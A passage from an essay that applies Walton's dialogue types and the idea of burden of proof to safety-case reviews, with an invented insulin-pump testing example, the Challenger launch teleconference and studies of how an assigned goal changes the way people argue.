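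A charge of inconsistency also has different results in the three types. Suppose a developer writes on one page of a safety case that staff service a valve every month, and on another that the plant runs for a year without anyone opening it. In persuasion, the developer can withdraw either statement and will probably keep the more helpful one. In an inquiry, someone has to check the service records. In deliberation, the inconsistency may be between goals. A company that wants both the lowest possible cost and a spare of every component will have to give something up, even though it has made no logical mistake.

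When a reviewer raises a hazard that the safety case doesn't list, people may disagree over how much she has to show. Suppose she asks whether a hospital scanner could reset an insulin pump. Requiring her to prove that it does would be unreasonable, since the developer has the pump and she may not. But if she had to show nothing, she could hold up the case indefinitely by naming hazards at random. A credible account of how a scanner might affect the pump should be enough to oblige the developer to check. In an inquiry, whoever has easier access to a scanner should run the test. A group deliberating over how to release the pump might skip the test and tell patients to take the pump off before a scan, if they can safely go without it for that long.

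### Charges of bias

Developers often have an interest in the result of a review, but this is a good objection to what they say only when the argument depends on someone's word. Yuan and Kelly reproduce a set of questions for testing appeals to expert opinion, including whether the expert is personally reliable and whether evidence backs up the opinion. A reviewer who can check more of the evidence herself has less need to rely on the expert.

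Yuan and Kelly suggest that if a reviewer doubts that a test was properly performed, the developer could appeal to the testers' experience. The reviewer may then ask who employs the testers and whether they would have lost anything if the test had failed. Their employer matters much less if the developer gives the reviewer the complete test logs and lets her repeat some of the tests.

In an inquiry, bias is a reason to check a result but not evidence that the result is wrong, since a biased tester may have found what an unbiased one would have. Interests matter differently in deliberation because the participants also vote. A product manager whose bonus depends on the release date may make an excellent suggestion, which the others can judge on its merits. They have a better reason to object to his conflict of interest if he also votes on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

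Leveson's point about confirmation bias works much better as an argument about how to organise reviews than as a challenge to a particular claim. It applies to every developer who sets out to show that a system is safe, so it cannot help a reviewer tell a sound case from an unsound one.

### Why the costs of delay cannot make a system safe

A developer might say, "This pump is safe, and every month you spend doubting it keeps patients on a worse treatment." Walton and Macagno call such reasoning a fallacy in persuasion, and Godden and Wells reject it in inquiry too. Walton's *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* explains what goes wrong, using an example from Nicholas Rescher's 1964 logic textbook. In the example, someone asserts that the United States had justice on its side in its war with Mexico in the 1840s, and adds that questioning this is unpatriotic and would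 comfort the country's enemies.

Walton separates two conclusions:

- **A:** The United States had justice on its side.
- **A+:** People should not publicly question whether the United States had justice on its side.

Comforting the enemy may be a reason to accept A+, at least during a war, but it is not a reason to accept A, which depends on matters such as who started the fighting and who had a claim to the territory. The two statements are so alike that a listener can easily mistake support for A+ for support for A. The developer's argument can lead to the same mistake. The harm to patients may be a reason to stop reviewing the pump and approve it, but it is not evidence of how often the pump fails.

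Walton also gives the example of arguing that a jury should find a defendant guilty because an acquittal would cause riots. The risk of riots is irrelevant to his guilt, but Walton points out that it may be relevant to other decisions, such as whether to move the trial or change its date. The consequences of delaying a pump can likewise justify hiring more reviewers, examining the worst hazards first, or letting some patients use the pump under supervision. People can do all of these without believing the pump is safe.

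The fallacy covers only appeals to the consequences of believing, asserting or questioning that the risk is acceptable. A reviewer assessing the risk still has to consider the consequences of the system itself, such as thousands of deaths from a cooling failure, because they are part of that risk.

The harm done by delay can also legitimately influence an inquiry through the standard of proof, which the participants have to choose. It is reasonable to demand more evidence when a mistaken approval would do great harm and less when waiting would. They should set the standard at the opening stage. Suppose they agree to accept 95 per cent confidence because collecting enough evidence for 99 per cent would take years. They have then already considered the patients and can judge the evidence without mentioning them again. If they instead agree on 99 per cent, reach 95 and only then consider the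 patients, they are lowering the standard to fit the result.

The wording of the claim matters in persuasion too. If a developer is trying to persuade the regulator that it should approve the pump now, the consequences of delay are relevant. They are out of order in the table because the claim there is only that the system is safe enough. A reviewer who accepts the broader claim as the topic has agreed to argue about patients, money and waiting lists as well as the pump's safety.

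Even in deliberation, some appeals to the harms of delay deserve little respect. Walton distinguishes a warning from a threat, in which the speaker commits to causing the bad consequences himself. An operator that says its old power station may break down this winter is giving a warning, which the group should check. If the operator says it will close the old station unless the regulator approves the new one by June, it is making a threat. Threats are a normal tactic in negotiation. The regulator may have prudent reasons to give way, but the threat provides no information about the new station's safety.

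### A better design elsewhere

A better alternative is normally irrelevant to whether the system under review is safe enough, just as a car with four airbags does not become dangerous when another manufacturer builds one with eight. The exception in the table covers ALARP claims, which are partly about the alternatives.

Challenges about alternatives are routine in deliberation. Walton lists questions for practical reasoning, which is reasoning from a goal to an action that would achieve it. Two of them are whether other actions would achieve the same goal and which of them would do so most efficiently. Anyone who recommends a system should therefore expect questions about competing systems.

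A reviewer whose only job is to test the safety claim may know of a better design. She should be able to mention it without pretending that the present design is unsafe. The simplest arrangement is to let her send a separate note to whoever decides on approval.

### Analogies with an earlier safe system

Developers can also defend a new system by comparing it with an old one that has a good record. Walton and Hyra (2018), in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, use two patterns of argument for such comparisons. The first suits persuasion about a fact, and the second suits deliberation:

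| | Analogy about what is true | Analogy about what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity premise | Case 1 is similar to case 2 | Situation 1 is similar to situation 2 |
| Base premise | A statement is true in case 1 | The right thing to do in situation 1 was a certain action |
| Conclusion | The statement is true in case 2 | The right thing to do in situation 2 is the same action |

Suppose an insulin pump, the Mark 1, failed less than once in a thousand demands, and its maker now wants approval for the Mark 2. If the maker is trying to persuade a reviewer that the Mark 2 is equally reliable, the two pumps have to be alike in whatever causes failures, but not in case colour or price. The reviewer should ask whether they have the same sensor, software and kind of patients.

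The analogy about what to do needs other similarities, such as similar alternatives to the pump. Suppose the regulator was right to approve the Mark 1 ten years ago, when the usual treatment failed twenty times in a thousand. If the usual treatment now fails only once in two thousand, approving the Mark 2 may be a mistake even if it is identical to the Mark 1.

A comparison can also be helpful as advice even when it is useless as evidence. An anaesthetic machine has little in common with an insulin pump, so its failure rate is no guide to the pump's. But if hospitals introduced the machine on a few wards first and discovered problems that the manufacturer had missed, they might introduce the pump in the same way.

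One can merge the two patterns by treating "the right thing to do is *x*" as one more statement that is true of both cases. Walton and Hyra consider this for an analogy between political activism in Saudi Arabia and walking through land mines. They object that it leaves out the danger the two activities share, which is the reason to go slowly. They prefer two analogies, one stating that both activities are dangerous and the other that both call for slow, careful steps. A developer could compare pumps in the same way. The Mark 2 has the same sensor as the Mark 1, so its readings will probably drift too. Weekly recalibration was the right response to drift in the Mark 1, so it is probably right for the Mark 2. A reviewer can then accept the prediction and reject the remedy, perhaps because the new patients live too far from a clinic.

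Walton and Hyra worry mainly that someone will act on an analogy that was only meant to settle a point of fact. One of their examples is a lawsuit over the ball Barry Bonds hit for his record 73rd home run of the 2001 season. Alex Popov had the ball in the webbing of his glove when a crowd knocked him down, and Patrick Hayashi picked it up. Law professors compared Popov with hunters and fishermen who had nearly caught an animal when somebody else took it. In one old case, a man had almost closed his net around some fish, but the court awarded them to the rival who caught them.

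Walton and Hyra treat the trial as persuasion, and they warn that accepting the similarity was not in itself a reason to decide for Hayashi. It could be only one premise among others in the judge's ruling. He split the value of the ball between the two men because giving all of it to either would have been unfair. Similarly, a regulator who agrees that the Mark 2 is as reliable as the Mark 1 has accepted one premise, and still has to decide whether patients should have the Mark 2.

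### An insulin pump that passed 3,000 tests

This example, with invented figures, shows the effect of one objection in each type of dialogue. An insulin pump measures a patient's blood sugar, calculates a dose and delivers it. Each time it has to do this is a demand, and the pump fails if the dose is outside safe limits. The developer claims that the probability of failure is below 0.001 per demand, and offers as evidence 3,000 independent test demands without a failure. The developer and the reviewer have agreed to require 95 per cent confidence.

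If the probability of failure on each demand is *p*, the chance that *n* independent demands all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 3,000 demands, the bound is about 0.000998. If the true failure probability were higher than that, the pump would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all the tests. The chance that the claim is true also depends on what one believed about the pump before testing it, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent. The claim needs at least 2,995 demands, so it passes narrowly.

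Such claims need a lot of testing. In one of Yuan and Kelly's examples, the conclusion that a pump will never deliver an excessive dose rests on 400 tests without one. Even if those tests had been a random sample of real demands, the formula would only put an upper bound of about 0.0075 on the probability of an excessive dose per demand.

The reviewer now reads the test logs and finds that 600 of the 3,000 demands did not include sensor drift, the gradual movement of a sensor's readings away from the true value. The sensor drifts all the time in real use, and the test plan required every demand to include drift. Yuan and Kelly recommend asking how accurately a set of tests reflects the system's real use, and these 600 do not reflect it. Excluding them leaves 2,400 demands and raises the bound to about 0.00125, which is above the limit.

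She is right to discard the 600 only because drift affects every real demand. If a fifth of real doses came from freshly calibrated sensors with no drift, the original mixture would have been correct.

**In persuasion**, the effect of her objection depends on what she has already conceded. If she has never accepted that the tests represent real use, she can deny it now. She has to support her statement about the 600 demands, which she can do with the logs. The developer must then explain why drift does not matter, run more tests or give up the claim. If he gives it up, she wins, even though nobody has shown that the pump fails too often.

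Suppose instead that she agreed at an earlier meeting that the tests represented real use. The developer can reply that she has accepted both the number of demands and their relevance, and that the bound follows by arithmetic. Persuasion dialogues normally allow retraction, so she can withdraw her concession, citing the logs. Under stricter rules she could not withdraw it, and she would lose the argument even though the pump was no safer than before. To avoid this, reviewers should make such concessions conditional on seeing the data.

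The developer's own commitments also matter. If he stated that all 3,000 demands included drift, she can point out the inconsistency. He may instead have marked the representativeness of the tests as an assumption, as the notation in *Computer-assisted safety argument review* allows. Marking it as an assumption does not make it true, and the logs are a reason to doubt it. He might point out that 2,400 successes still support the claim with about 91 per cent confidence. She may find that persuasive, but the agreed standard does not require her to accept it.

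**In an inquiry**, what she conceded makes no difference. The claim is still unproved because 91 per cent is below the standard, though the pump has never failed, so the claim has not been disproved either. The participants need about 595 more valid demands without a failure to bring the total to 2,995. They would also want to know why so many tests had left out drift, since the same mistake might have affected the other 2,400.

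One failure among the new tests would not disprove the claim. A single failure in 2,995 demands is a rate of about 0.0003, well below the limit. However, the participants would then need roughly 4,740 demands in total, with no further failures, to prove the claim to the same standard. Disproving it with 95 per cent confidence would take about seven failures in 3,000 demands. If the engineers corrected the cause of a failure, the pump would be different and they might have to start counting again.

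**In deliberation**, the participants compare their options. They might release the pump as it is, release it with a cap on the size of each dose, or delay it until the testers have run the missing demands. During a delay, patients would remain on an existing treatment that fails on 0.004 of demands. Even if the pump's failure rate were at its upper bound of 0.00125, it would fail less than a third as often.

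If the extra tests take thirty days and 1,000 patients are waiting, each needing five doses a day, they will need 150,000 doses during the delay. Over those doses, the existing treatment would fail about 600 times, and the pump, at the upper bound of its failure rate, about 190 times. Waiting for proof would therefore mean roughly 400 more failures, or even more if the pump's true failure rate is below that bound.

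The comparison assumes that one failure is as bad as another. A patient who misjudges an injection may notice and correct it, whereas a pump with a drifting sensor might give the same patient too much insulin several times in a row. A cap would limit each overdose but might leave some patients with high blood sugar. The testers would also have to check that the capped pump still worked properly. The reviewer should also ask where the figure of 0.004 came from. If it comes from patients who were less ill than those waiting for the pump, it has the same fault as the 600 tests.

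If the law makes the 0.001 limit an essential criterion, the group cannot release the pump to everyone on the ground that the existing treatment is worse. But the existing treatment fails the same criterion by a factor of four, so the group has good reason to ask whoever set the limit to allow a restricted release. On these figures, it looks better to give the capped pump to patients who can have their blood sugar checked by nurses, while the testers run the missing demands, than to make everyone wait. The safety case should still describe the 0.001 claim as unproved, because its next readers may be choosing for patients who have a better treatment available.

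## When a review changes from one type to another

The insulin pump's reviewers began by asking whether it failed less than once in a thousand demands and ended by choosing which patients should have it. Walton calls this a dialectical shift, a change from one type of dialogue to another during an argument. Shifts are common and often useful, but in a safety review they can change who has to prove what, and the participants may not notice until afterwards.

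### Hanging a picture

In the standard example, two people deliberating over how to hang a picture conclude that they need a hammer and a nail. One knows where to find a hammer and the other has a fair idea where to get a nail, so they start negotiating over who will fetch what. The negotiation is embedded in the deliberation, meaning it fits into the first dialogue and helps it towards its goal. If neither will fetch the hammer, they have to reconsider how to hang the picture. They might telephone a handyman, which would shift the dialogue again, to information-seeking.

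Walton contrasts this with a pay negotiation between a union and an employer that turns into a quarrel. The quarrel does not help the negotiation and may end it, for example by leading to a strike.

A new dialogue can also replace the old one without being embedded in it. Walton and Macagno mention negotiators who finish their business, meet in a bar and argue about football. This change is harmless because they have closed the first dialogue and nobody thinks the football argument is part of the deal.

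### Judging a shift by the dialogue it interrupts

Žagar (2018), in *Between Fallacies and More Fallacies?*, sets out Walton's test of whether a shift is legitimate. It comes down to four questions:

1. What type of dialogue were the participants originally supposed to be having?
2. What type are they having now?
3. Does the new dialogue support the goals of the original one, or at least leave people free to pursue them, or does it block them?
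4. Did the original participants agree to the shift, or did one party make it alone or force it on the others?

The last two questions can have conflicting answers. A regulator who interrupts an argument to demand a missing test log shifts to information-seeking without asking anyone, but helps the review. An operator and a reviewer may agree to trade one finding for another, which defeats the purpose of the review. Žagar doesn't rank the questions. In safety reviews, the third question should probably get more weight, because the people an accident would harm have not agreed to the change.

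Macagno (2008), in *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory*, adds that a shift is relevant only if it serves the original dialogue's purpose and the participants' shared goals. In one of his examples, a 63-year-old woman with peritonitis refused an operation after doctors told her that she would probably die without it. Her family said that she was behaving abnormally and that they would blame the surgeon if he did not operate and she died. The surgeon was deliberating over her treatment, but by threatening him the family treated the matter as a conflict between his interests and theirs. Macagno calls the threat irrelevant. The remark about her behaviour seems relevant, since it bears on whether she was fit to refuse, but a surgeon annoyed by the threat could easily have ignored that remark.

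Macagno also thinks that the parties' roles affect which moves are acceptable. A mother may tell her son to do his homework or lose his video games for a week, but a teacher may not. By the same reasoning, a regulator with legal powers can properly tell an operator to hand over its test results or keep the plant shut, but an operator has no authority to threaten the regulator.

Some shifts are hidden from the start. Macagno describes news reports that support one side of a controversy while appearing only to inform. A company's summary of its own safety case can do the same, and a board member who thinks the summary is neutral has no reason to look for the arguments it leaves out.

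### What changes along with the type

The table lists five shifts that a safety review is likely to go through. It combines Walton's accounts of the separate types with inferences about how a review moves from one to another.

| Shift | Burden of proof | Standard of proof | Earlier concessions | Duty to share information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry to persuasion | Passes from everyone to whoever defends the safety claim | Drops from proof to whatever the other side will accept | Parties can retract them, or use them against each other | Lapses unless the law or the terms of the review preserve it |
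| Persuasion to deliberation | Ends for the safety claim. Anyone who recommends an option has to justify it | Becomes "the best available option" unless the group keeps a safety limit | People may mistake points granted for the sake of argument for agreed facts | Expands to cover preferences as well as facts |
| Deliberation to embedded persuasion | Falls on whoever asserted the disputed fact | Only as high as the choice requires | Points settled here become premises of the deliberation | Continues, because the group still needs the facts |
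| Any type to negotiation | Nobody has to prove the safety claim | Terms that both sides can live with | Become goods to exchange | Each side may conceal how much it would accept |
| Any type to a quarrel | Nobody respects it | Whoever comes off better | Become ammunition | Collapses |

**From inquiry to persuasion.** Suppose the pump's developer and the reviewer are working together to find out why 600 tests left out sensor drift. One of the developer's engineers mentions that the sensor also misreads when a patient has a fever. This threatens the whole safety case, so the developer's managers take over the correspondence and tell staff to answer only the questions the reviewer asks.

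Part of this change is normal. Walton and Macagno observe that a person who reaches a conclusion in an inquiry will then try to convince the others, which helps the inquiry as long as everyone can still see the data. Withholding the fever results would block the inquiry. The reviewer can also damage it by quoting the engineer's remark as an admission that the pump is unsafe, because other engineers will learn to keep quiet. She should treat the remark as a lead for both sides to check.

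**From persuasion to deliberation.** The developer has reached 91 per cent confidence, but the agreed standard is 95 and the hospital has to decide by Friday. Walton and Macagno say that shifts from persuasion to deliberation are usually not good. It is safest to end the persuasion dialogue before starting the deliberation. The developer and the reviewer record that the claim is unproved, and the people with authority then discuss what to do in the meantime.

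Deliberators, unlike persuaders, have to be willing to share their information and preferences. A developer that left some poor early tests out of its argument should now disclose them and say whether it will lose a contract if the hospital waits. The chair could ask each side what it left out while it was arguing. The reviewer may earlier have said "suppose the tests do represent real use" to examine the next step of the argument. She should make sure that this supposition does not appear in the hospital's papers as her opinion.

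**From deliberation to embedded persuasion.** While the group is choosing between the pump and the existing treatment, a nurse disputes the treatment's stated failure rate of 0.004. The group has to settle this before it can compare the two. Walton and Macagno give the example of people deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor who consult experts about reactor safety.

The group can easily make two mistakes here. It may vote on the figure as if it were a preference, though a vote can't change how often a treatment fails. Or the person who wins the factual argument may act as if that also settled the decision.

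**From any type to negotiation.** Walton and Macagno describe a homeowner whose building contract requires concrete foundations but does not say how deep. The contractor suggests two feet, but the owner thinks five is closer to normal. The contractor replies that he gave way over steel girders for the roof, so it is the owner's turn to give way over the foundations. A sensible owner would reject this argument and ask what the government specifies for such soil, how deep the neighbours' foundations are and how great the risk of earthquakes is.

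A reviewer should respond in the same way to an operator who offers to accept her finding on fire if she drops the one on cooling. They can negotiate who will repeat a test and by what date, but they should not negotiate whether the test succeeded. A reviewer who gives up a finding in exchange for something has not accepted that it was wrong, and the record will mislead later readers if it suggests that she did.

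**From any type to a quarrel.** Macagno mentions an airline whose new chief executive cut costs. The union began to portray him as a devil, the negotiations broke down and the company went bankrupt. Walton allows that quarrels can be cathartic, so a short one may help a review team, but the team should not use it to settle any question. Even if the operator's manager says the reviewer has always wanted to ruin the company, her finding on cooling still needs an answer.

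### "Not proved safe" and "no objection"

The most dangerous confusion arises when a review shifts from persuasion to deliberation. A reviewer reports that the developer has not shown the pump to be safe enough. Someone summarises this as "the reviewer has not shown that the pump is unsafe", which is true but reverses the burden of proof. Someone else then reads the summary as "the reviewer has no objection to release", which is false and mistakes a judgement about the evidence for a position on what to do.

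People who reason this way are using an argument from ignorance, which Macagno sets out as follows:

1. If A were true, we would know that A is true.
2. We do not know that A is true.
3. Therefore A is not true.

When A is "the pump fails too often", the first premise holds only if the tests would have revealed a high failure rate. Tests that leave out sensor drift might not reveal it.

Walton and Macagno wrote in 2007 that such arguments are reasonable in an inquiry but mostly fallacious in deliberation. A year later, Macagno wrote that they can be reasonable in deliberation when people lack evidence and have to choose. His example is someone who does not know of any skunk in a cabin and concludes that there isn't one. The two positions are compatible if deliberators treat the conclusion only as something to act on. A hiker who needs shelter may assume there is no skunk and enter the cabin,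 but is not entitled to report that there is none.

The burden of proof also matters here. Macagno describes a customer who says she left a dress at a dry cleaner's but has lost the receipt. The cleaner's books contain no record of the dress, and the judge finds for the cleaner because the customer had to prove delivery. She could not win by replying that the cleaner had failed to prove she never brought it in. A developer who tells a reviewer "you can't show that it's unsafe" is making the same kind of argument, even though the developer has to show that the system is safe.

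The hospital can still use an unproved pump, and the last section gave reasons for doing so with some patients. But someone has to make that decision and state that the claim is unproved, which patients will get the pump, why, and on whose authority. If nobody states this, the pump may reach patients because each person involved thought somebody else had found it safe.

### The Challenger teleconference

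On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, with seven people on board, because a seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, had argued by telephone that it would be too cold to launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, took testimony from people at both ends of the call.

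Each joint in the boosters had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a secondary one behind it. On the coldest previous launch the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past the primary seals. The forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that the cold would harden the rubber and slow the sealing, which he compared to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

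The shuttle's readiness reviews were normally persuasion, with the burden of proof on the contractor. Contractors certified in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready, and NASA examined those claims. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, testified that his company had always had to defend its claim to be ready.

The first call that evening, at 5.45, is harder to classify because two of the people on it understood it differently. Judson Lovingood, of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought that Thiokol was only beginning an inquiry by raising questions for the right people to look into. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had told a colleague that this should be an engineering decision, not a programme management one.

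**Reversal of the burden.** On the second call, at about 8.45, the engineers presented their charts and Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C). George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled. He later said he had been referring to some of the data and Thiokol's interpretation of it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, argued that the secondary seal would work. He also objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful flights without it.

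Lund described the effect on him: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He admitted that he should have noticed the change but had not. Boisjoly felt it at the time. In the terms of Walton's global burden of proof, the change was roughly this:

| | Usual readiness review | Evening of 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the burden | Thiokol | Thiokol |
| Statement to prove | The motor is ready to fly | The motor will not work |
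| Standard | Enough data to justify launching | Absolute proof |

The evidence could not prove either statement, so the usual burden would have stopped the launch, while the new one allowed it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out how unreasonable the new burden was. If the engineers had proved that all the seals would fail, they would have been wrong, because five of them did not fail.

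Hardy disagreed that anything unusual had happened. He testified that there had been penetrating questions on all sides, as in many earlier reviews, and that nobody had prevented anyone from speaking. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together".

Much of NASA's questioning was fair. Thiokol had asserted that 53°F was the limit, so it had a local burden to explain why the limit was not 45°F or 60°F. Mulloy also had evidence from two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F (−1°C), though in a test device and not in a real joint. But refuting a limit of 53°F does not show that a launch in the twenties is safe. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F, so *n*, the number of successful trials in the formula from the pump example, was zero,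 and (1 − *p*)⁰ = 1 whatever the value of *p*. The flight record therefore put no upper bound on the chance of failure in greater cold. That evening, McDonald could understand why NASA disputed 53°F, but not how it could accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F (4°C), when he understood the motor to be qualified only down to that temperature.

At about 10.30 Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over their objections again. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said that they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion in which people disagreed about the facts, so somebody had to use judgement.

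The technical argument had become a deliberation among four people. Boisjoly did not object to that in principle, and told the Commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. The problem was that when the call resumed, Joe Kilminster, who was in charge of Thiokol's booster programmes, did not tell NASA that his company had chosen to accept a risk against its engineers' advice. He said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, gave technical reasons for confidence in the seals and recommended launching. The line had been on mute during the private discussion, so NASA's staff had heard none of it, including Mason's clear announcement of the shift, and could easily take the recommendation for the result of further analysis.

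The shift was illegitimate by Walton's test. The original goal was to find out whether the boosters were ready, and the managers treated "inconclusive" as if it answered the question. The engineers had not agreed to the change, and NASA did not know about it. It is less clear whether anyone forced it. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that Hardy's remark had made little difference to him. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at NASA's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". If so, the review also involved some negotiation, even if nobody bargained aloud. McDonald had spent part of the previous week negotiating a later contract with the same NASA centre.

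Hardy had said earlier that he would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation. This concession depended on the company's official position, not on what its engineers thought, so it gave no protection once the managers changed that position.

Hardy and Mulloy remembered that Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed and that nobody replied. Boisjoly said nobody polled him. At five the next morning, William Lucas, the director of the NASA centre, heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been resolved. The two senior officials responsible for the launch, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, did not hear about the concern. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch, though that is easier to say after an accident.

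### Ice on the launch pad

The Commission did find that NASA seemed to have reversed the burden of proof, but it said so about a different contractor. Overnight, ice had formed on the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, could not predict where the ice would go when the engines fired. Its objection grew weaker each time somebody passed it on:

- Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers at the launch site to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch.
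- Robert Glaysher, one of those managers, remembered telling NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly.
- Aldrich, who chaired the meeting, remembered Glaysher declining to give an unqualified "go" because of a small risk that nobody could quantify. He added that Glaysher had not asked or insisted that NASA should not launch.

John Peller, Rockwell's vice president for engineering, told NASA by telephone that the company could not prove it was safe to launch. He pointed out that NASA normally asked contractors to prove safety. He never used the words "no-go", and NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not interpret Rockwell's position as a no-go.

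The Commission blamed both Rockwell, for making an ambiguous recommendation, and NASA, for appearing to require proof that the launch was unsafe. This episode shows how an objection can disappear, but not that anyone died as a result, because the ice did not cause the accident.

### Diane Vaughan's explanation

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the teleconference in a book published on the tenth anniversary of the accident. In her view, engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the O-rings as normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken the rules under pressure to launch. During the teleconference, people followed NASA's usual practice of demanding quantitative evidence, which Thiokol's engineers did not have.

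Some of the Commission's own evidence supports her. After a seal failed in 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Even Boisjoly's main chart that evening came from an earlier presentation that included the reasons for continuing to fly. Hardy's impression that the review was ordinary also fits her account.

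Lund's testimony fits it less well, because he said he had never known NASA's people to take that position before that evening. Both accounts may be partly right. Walton and Macagno allow for gradual shifts as well as sudden ones, so years of successful flights could have weakened the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to launch, and a single conversation could then have reversed it.

### Keeping track of a shift

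Some precautions follow from this. Only parts of the first two come directly from the sources.

1. **Ask each reviewer by name for a verdict.** General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, said that in the launch conferences he had attended the question was simply "go" or "no-go", and that "maybe" was not an answer. It is an inference that reviewers should also be able to answer "not shown to be safe", and that this should count as "no-go" until someone with authority overrules it in writing.
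2. **Send open objections to everyone who decides.** The Commission criticised NASA for having no system that obliged all levels of management to consider launch constraints and waivers. Extending this to engineers' objections is an inference, though a short one.
3. **Announce the shift to everyone in the original dialogue.** This is an inference from Walton's question about agreement. Mason's announcement reached only his own colleagues.
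4. **Restate the burden and the standard after each shift.** This is an inference from Lund's admission that he failed to notice the reversal. The chair might say, "We are still asking whether Thiokol has shown that the boosters are ready."
5. **Record the result of the first dialogue before starting the second.** This is an inference from the way negotiators can close a deal before arguing about football. Thiokol's fax could have stated that the engineers still advised against launching and that the managers had decided otherwise.

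These precautions are worth the trouble when a shift changes who has to prove something, how well they have to prove it or who decides, but not whenever someone stops to ask for a document. They work better for sudden shifts than for gradual ones. If Vaughan is right, people at the teleconference could have restated the burden of proof as they understood it and still got it wrong, because their understanding had drifted over several years. A reviewer can guard against this by keeping the original wording of the safety claim and its standard of proof, and reading both out before each decision.

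## Evidence that the assigned goal changes how people argue

A chair who tells a meeting "this is now an inquiry" assumes that changing the goal will change how people argue. Education researchers have tested a similar assumption by asking some pairs of people to persuade each other and others to reach agreement. The goal affects what people say, but the effect depends on their age and experience, and agreement is not always the better goal.

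### Undergraduates and graduate students on capital punishment

In *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, Felton and Crowell (2022) compared 162 first-year college students, who were novice arguers, with a more experienced group of 78 law students and 74 doctoral students in science. Participants stated by email whether they supported capital punishment, and Felton and Crowell paired each with someone from the same group who disagreed. The researchers randomly told each of the 157 pairs either to try to persuade their partner or to try to reach consensus. The pairs then discussed capital punishment in an online chat to prepare for writing an essay.

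An assistant removed anything from the transcripts that would reveal a pair's goal or experience. Felton and Crowell sorted the remarks into types, such as a request for clarification or a concession, and grouped 26 of these types into 13 purposes. Both of them coded 12 per cent of the dialogues, with close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then calculated what share of each dialogue served each purpose. Four purposes had distributions too skewed for their statistical test, and seven of the other nine showed significant differences:

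| Purpose | Who pursued it more | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching consensus | Pairs with a consensus goal | 36.96 | < .01 |
| Reviewing progress | Pairs with a consensus goal | 8.02 | < .01 |
| Restating the partner's argument | Experienced arguers | 14.81 | < .01 |
| Securing commitments | Experienced arguers | 8.77 | < .01 |
| Inviting the partner to elaborate | Experienced arguers | 4.76 | < .05 |
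| Critically evaluating arguments | Novices | 7.46 | < .01 |
| Making new claims | Novices with a persuasion goal | 6.63 | .01 |

F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so a larger F is less likely to arise by chance. The largest F here is the least surprising, because pairs told to seek consensus spent more of their time accepting, rejecting and qualifying positions, which is roughly what they had been instructed to do.

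Whether people were assigned to persuade or to seek agreement had no significant effect on how often they criticised each other's arguments. The persuasion goal did lead novices to keep introducing new claims instead of answering the last one, which Felton and Crowell thought looked more like a quarrel than like persuasion. The graduate students did not do this. In one of their exchanges, Yasmin is trying to persuade Talia but twice revises her own argument when Talia makes a good point.

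A professional assessor instructed to oppose a safety case may therefore behave more like Yasmin than like a first-year student. However, the graduate students were also older and better educated, and had chosen careers that involve argument, so practice in arguing may not explain the difference. Felton and Crowell could not analyse four of the purposes, including withdrawing an argument, which is what a reviewer most wants from a proponent who is wrong. They also did not measure what anyone learned.

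The consensus condition is an imperfect model of deliberation too. The students were trying to agree on an opinion about capital punishment, which they had no power to abolish, so they were not deliberating over an action by the test that Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton applied to online debates.

### Twelve-year-olds choosing an energy supply

An earlier experiment did measure learning. Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert (2009), in *Deliberation versus Dispute*, worked with pupils at a secondary school near Tarragona in Spain. Over eight lessons, the pupils considered problems such as whether to build a nuclear power station or a wind farm. Thirty-one of them argued to persuade a partner who disagreed, 34 argued to reach consensus, and 35 studied the same material alone. Before and after the lessons, they answered factual questions and wrote an energy plan, which the researchers marked for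 the quality of its argument. The average scores out of 10 were:

| Group | Facts, before | Facts, after | Argument, before | Argument, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Consensus | 1.7 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
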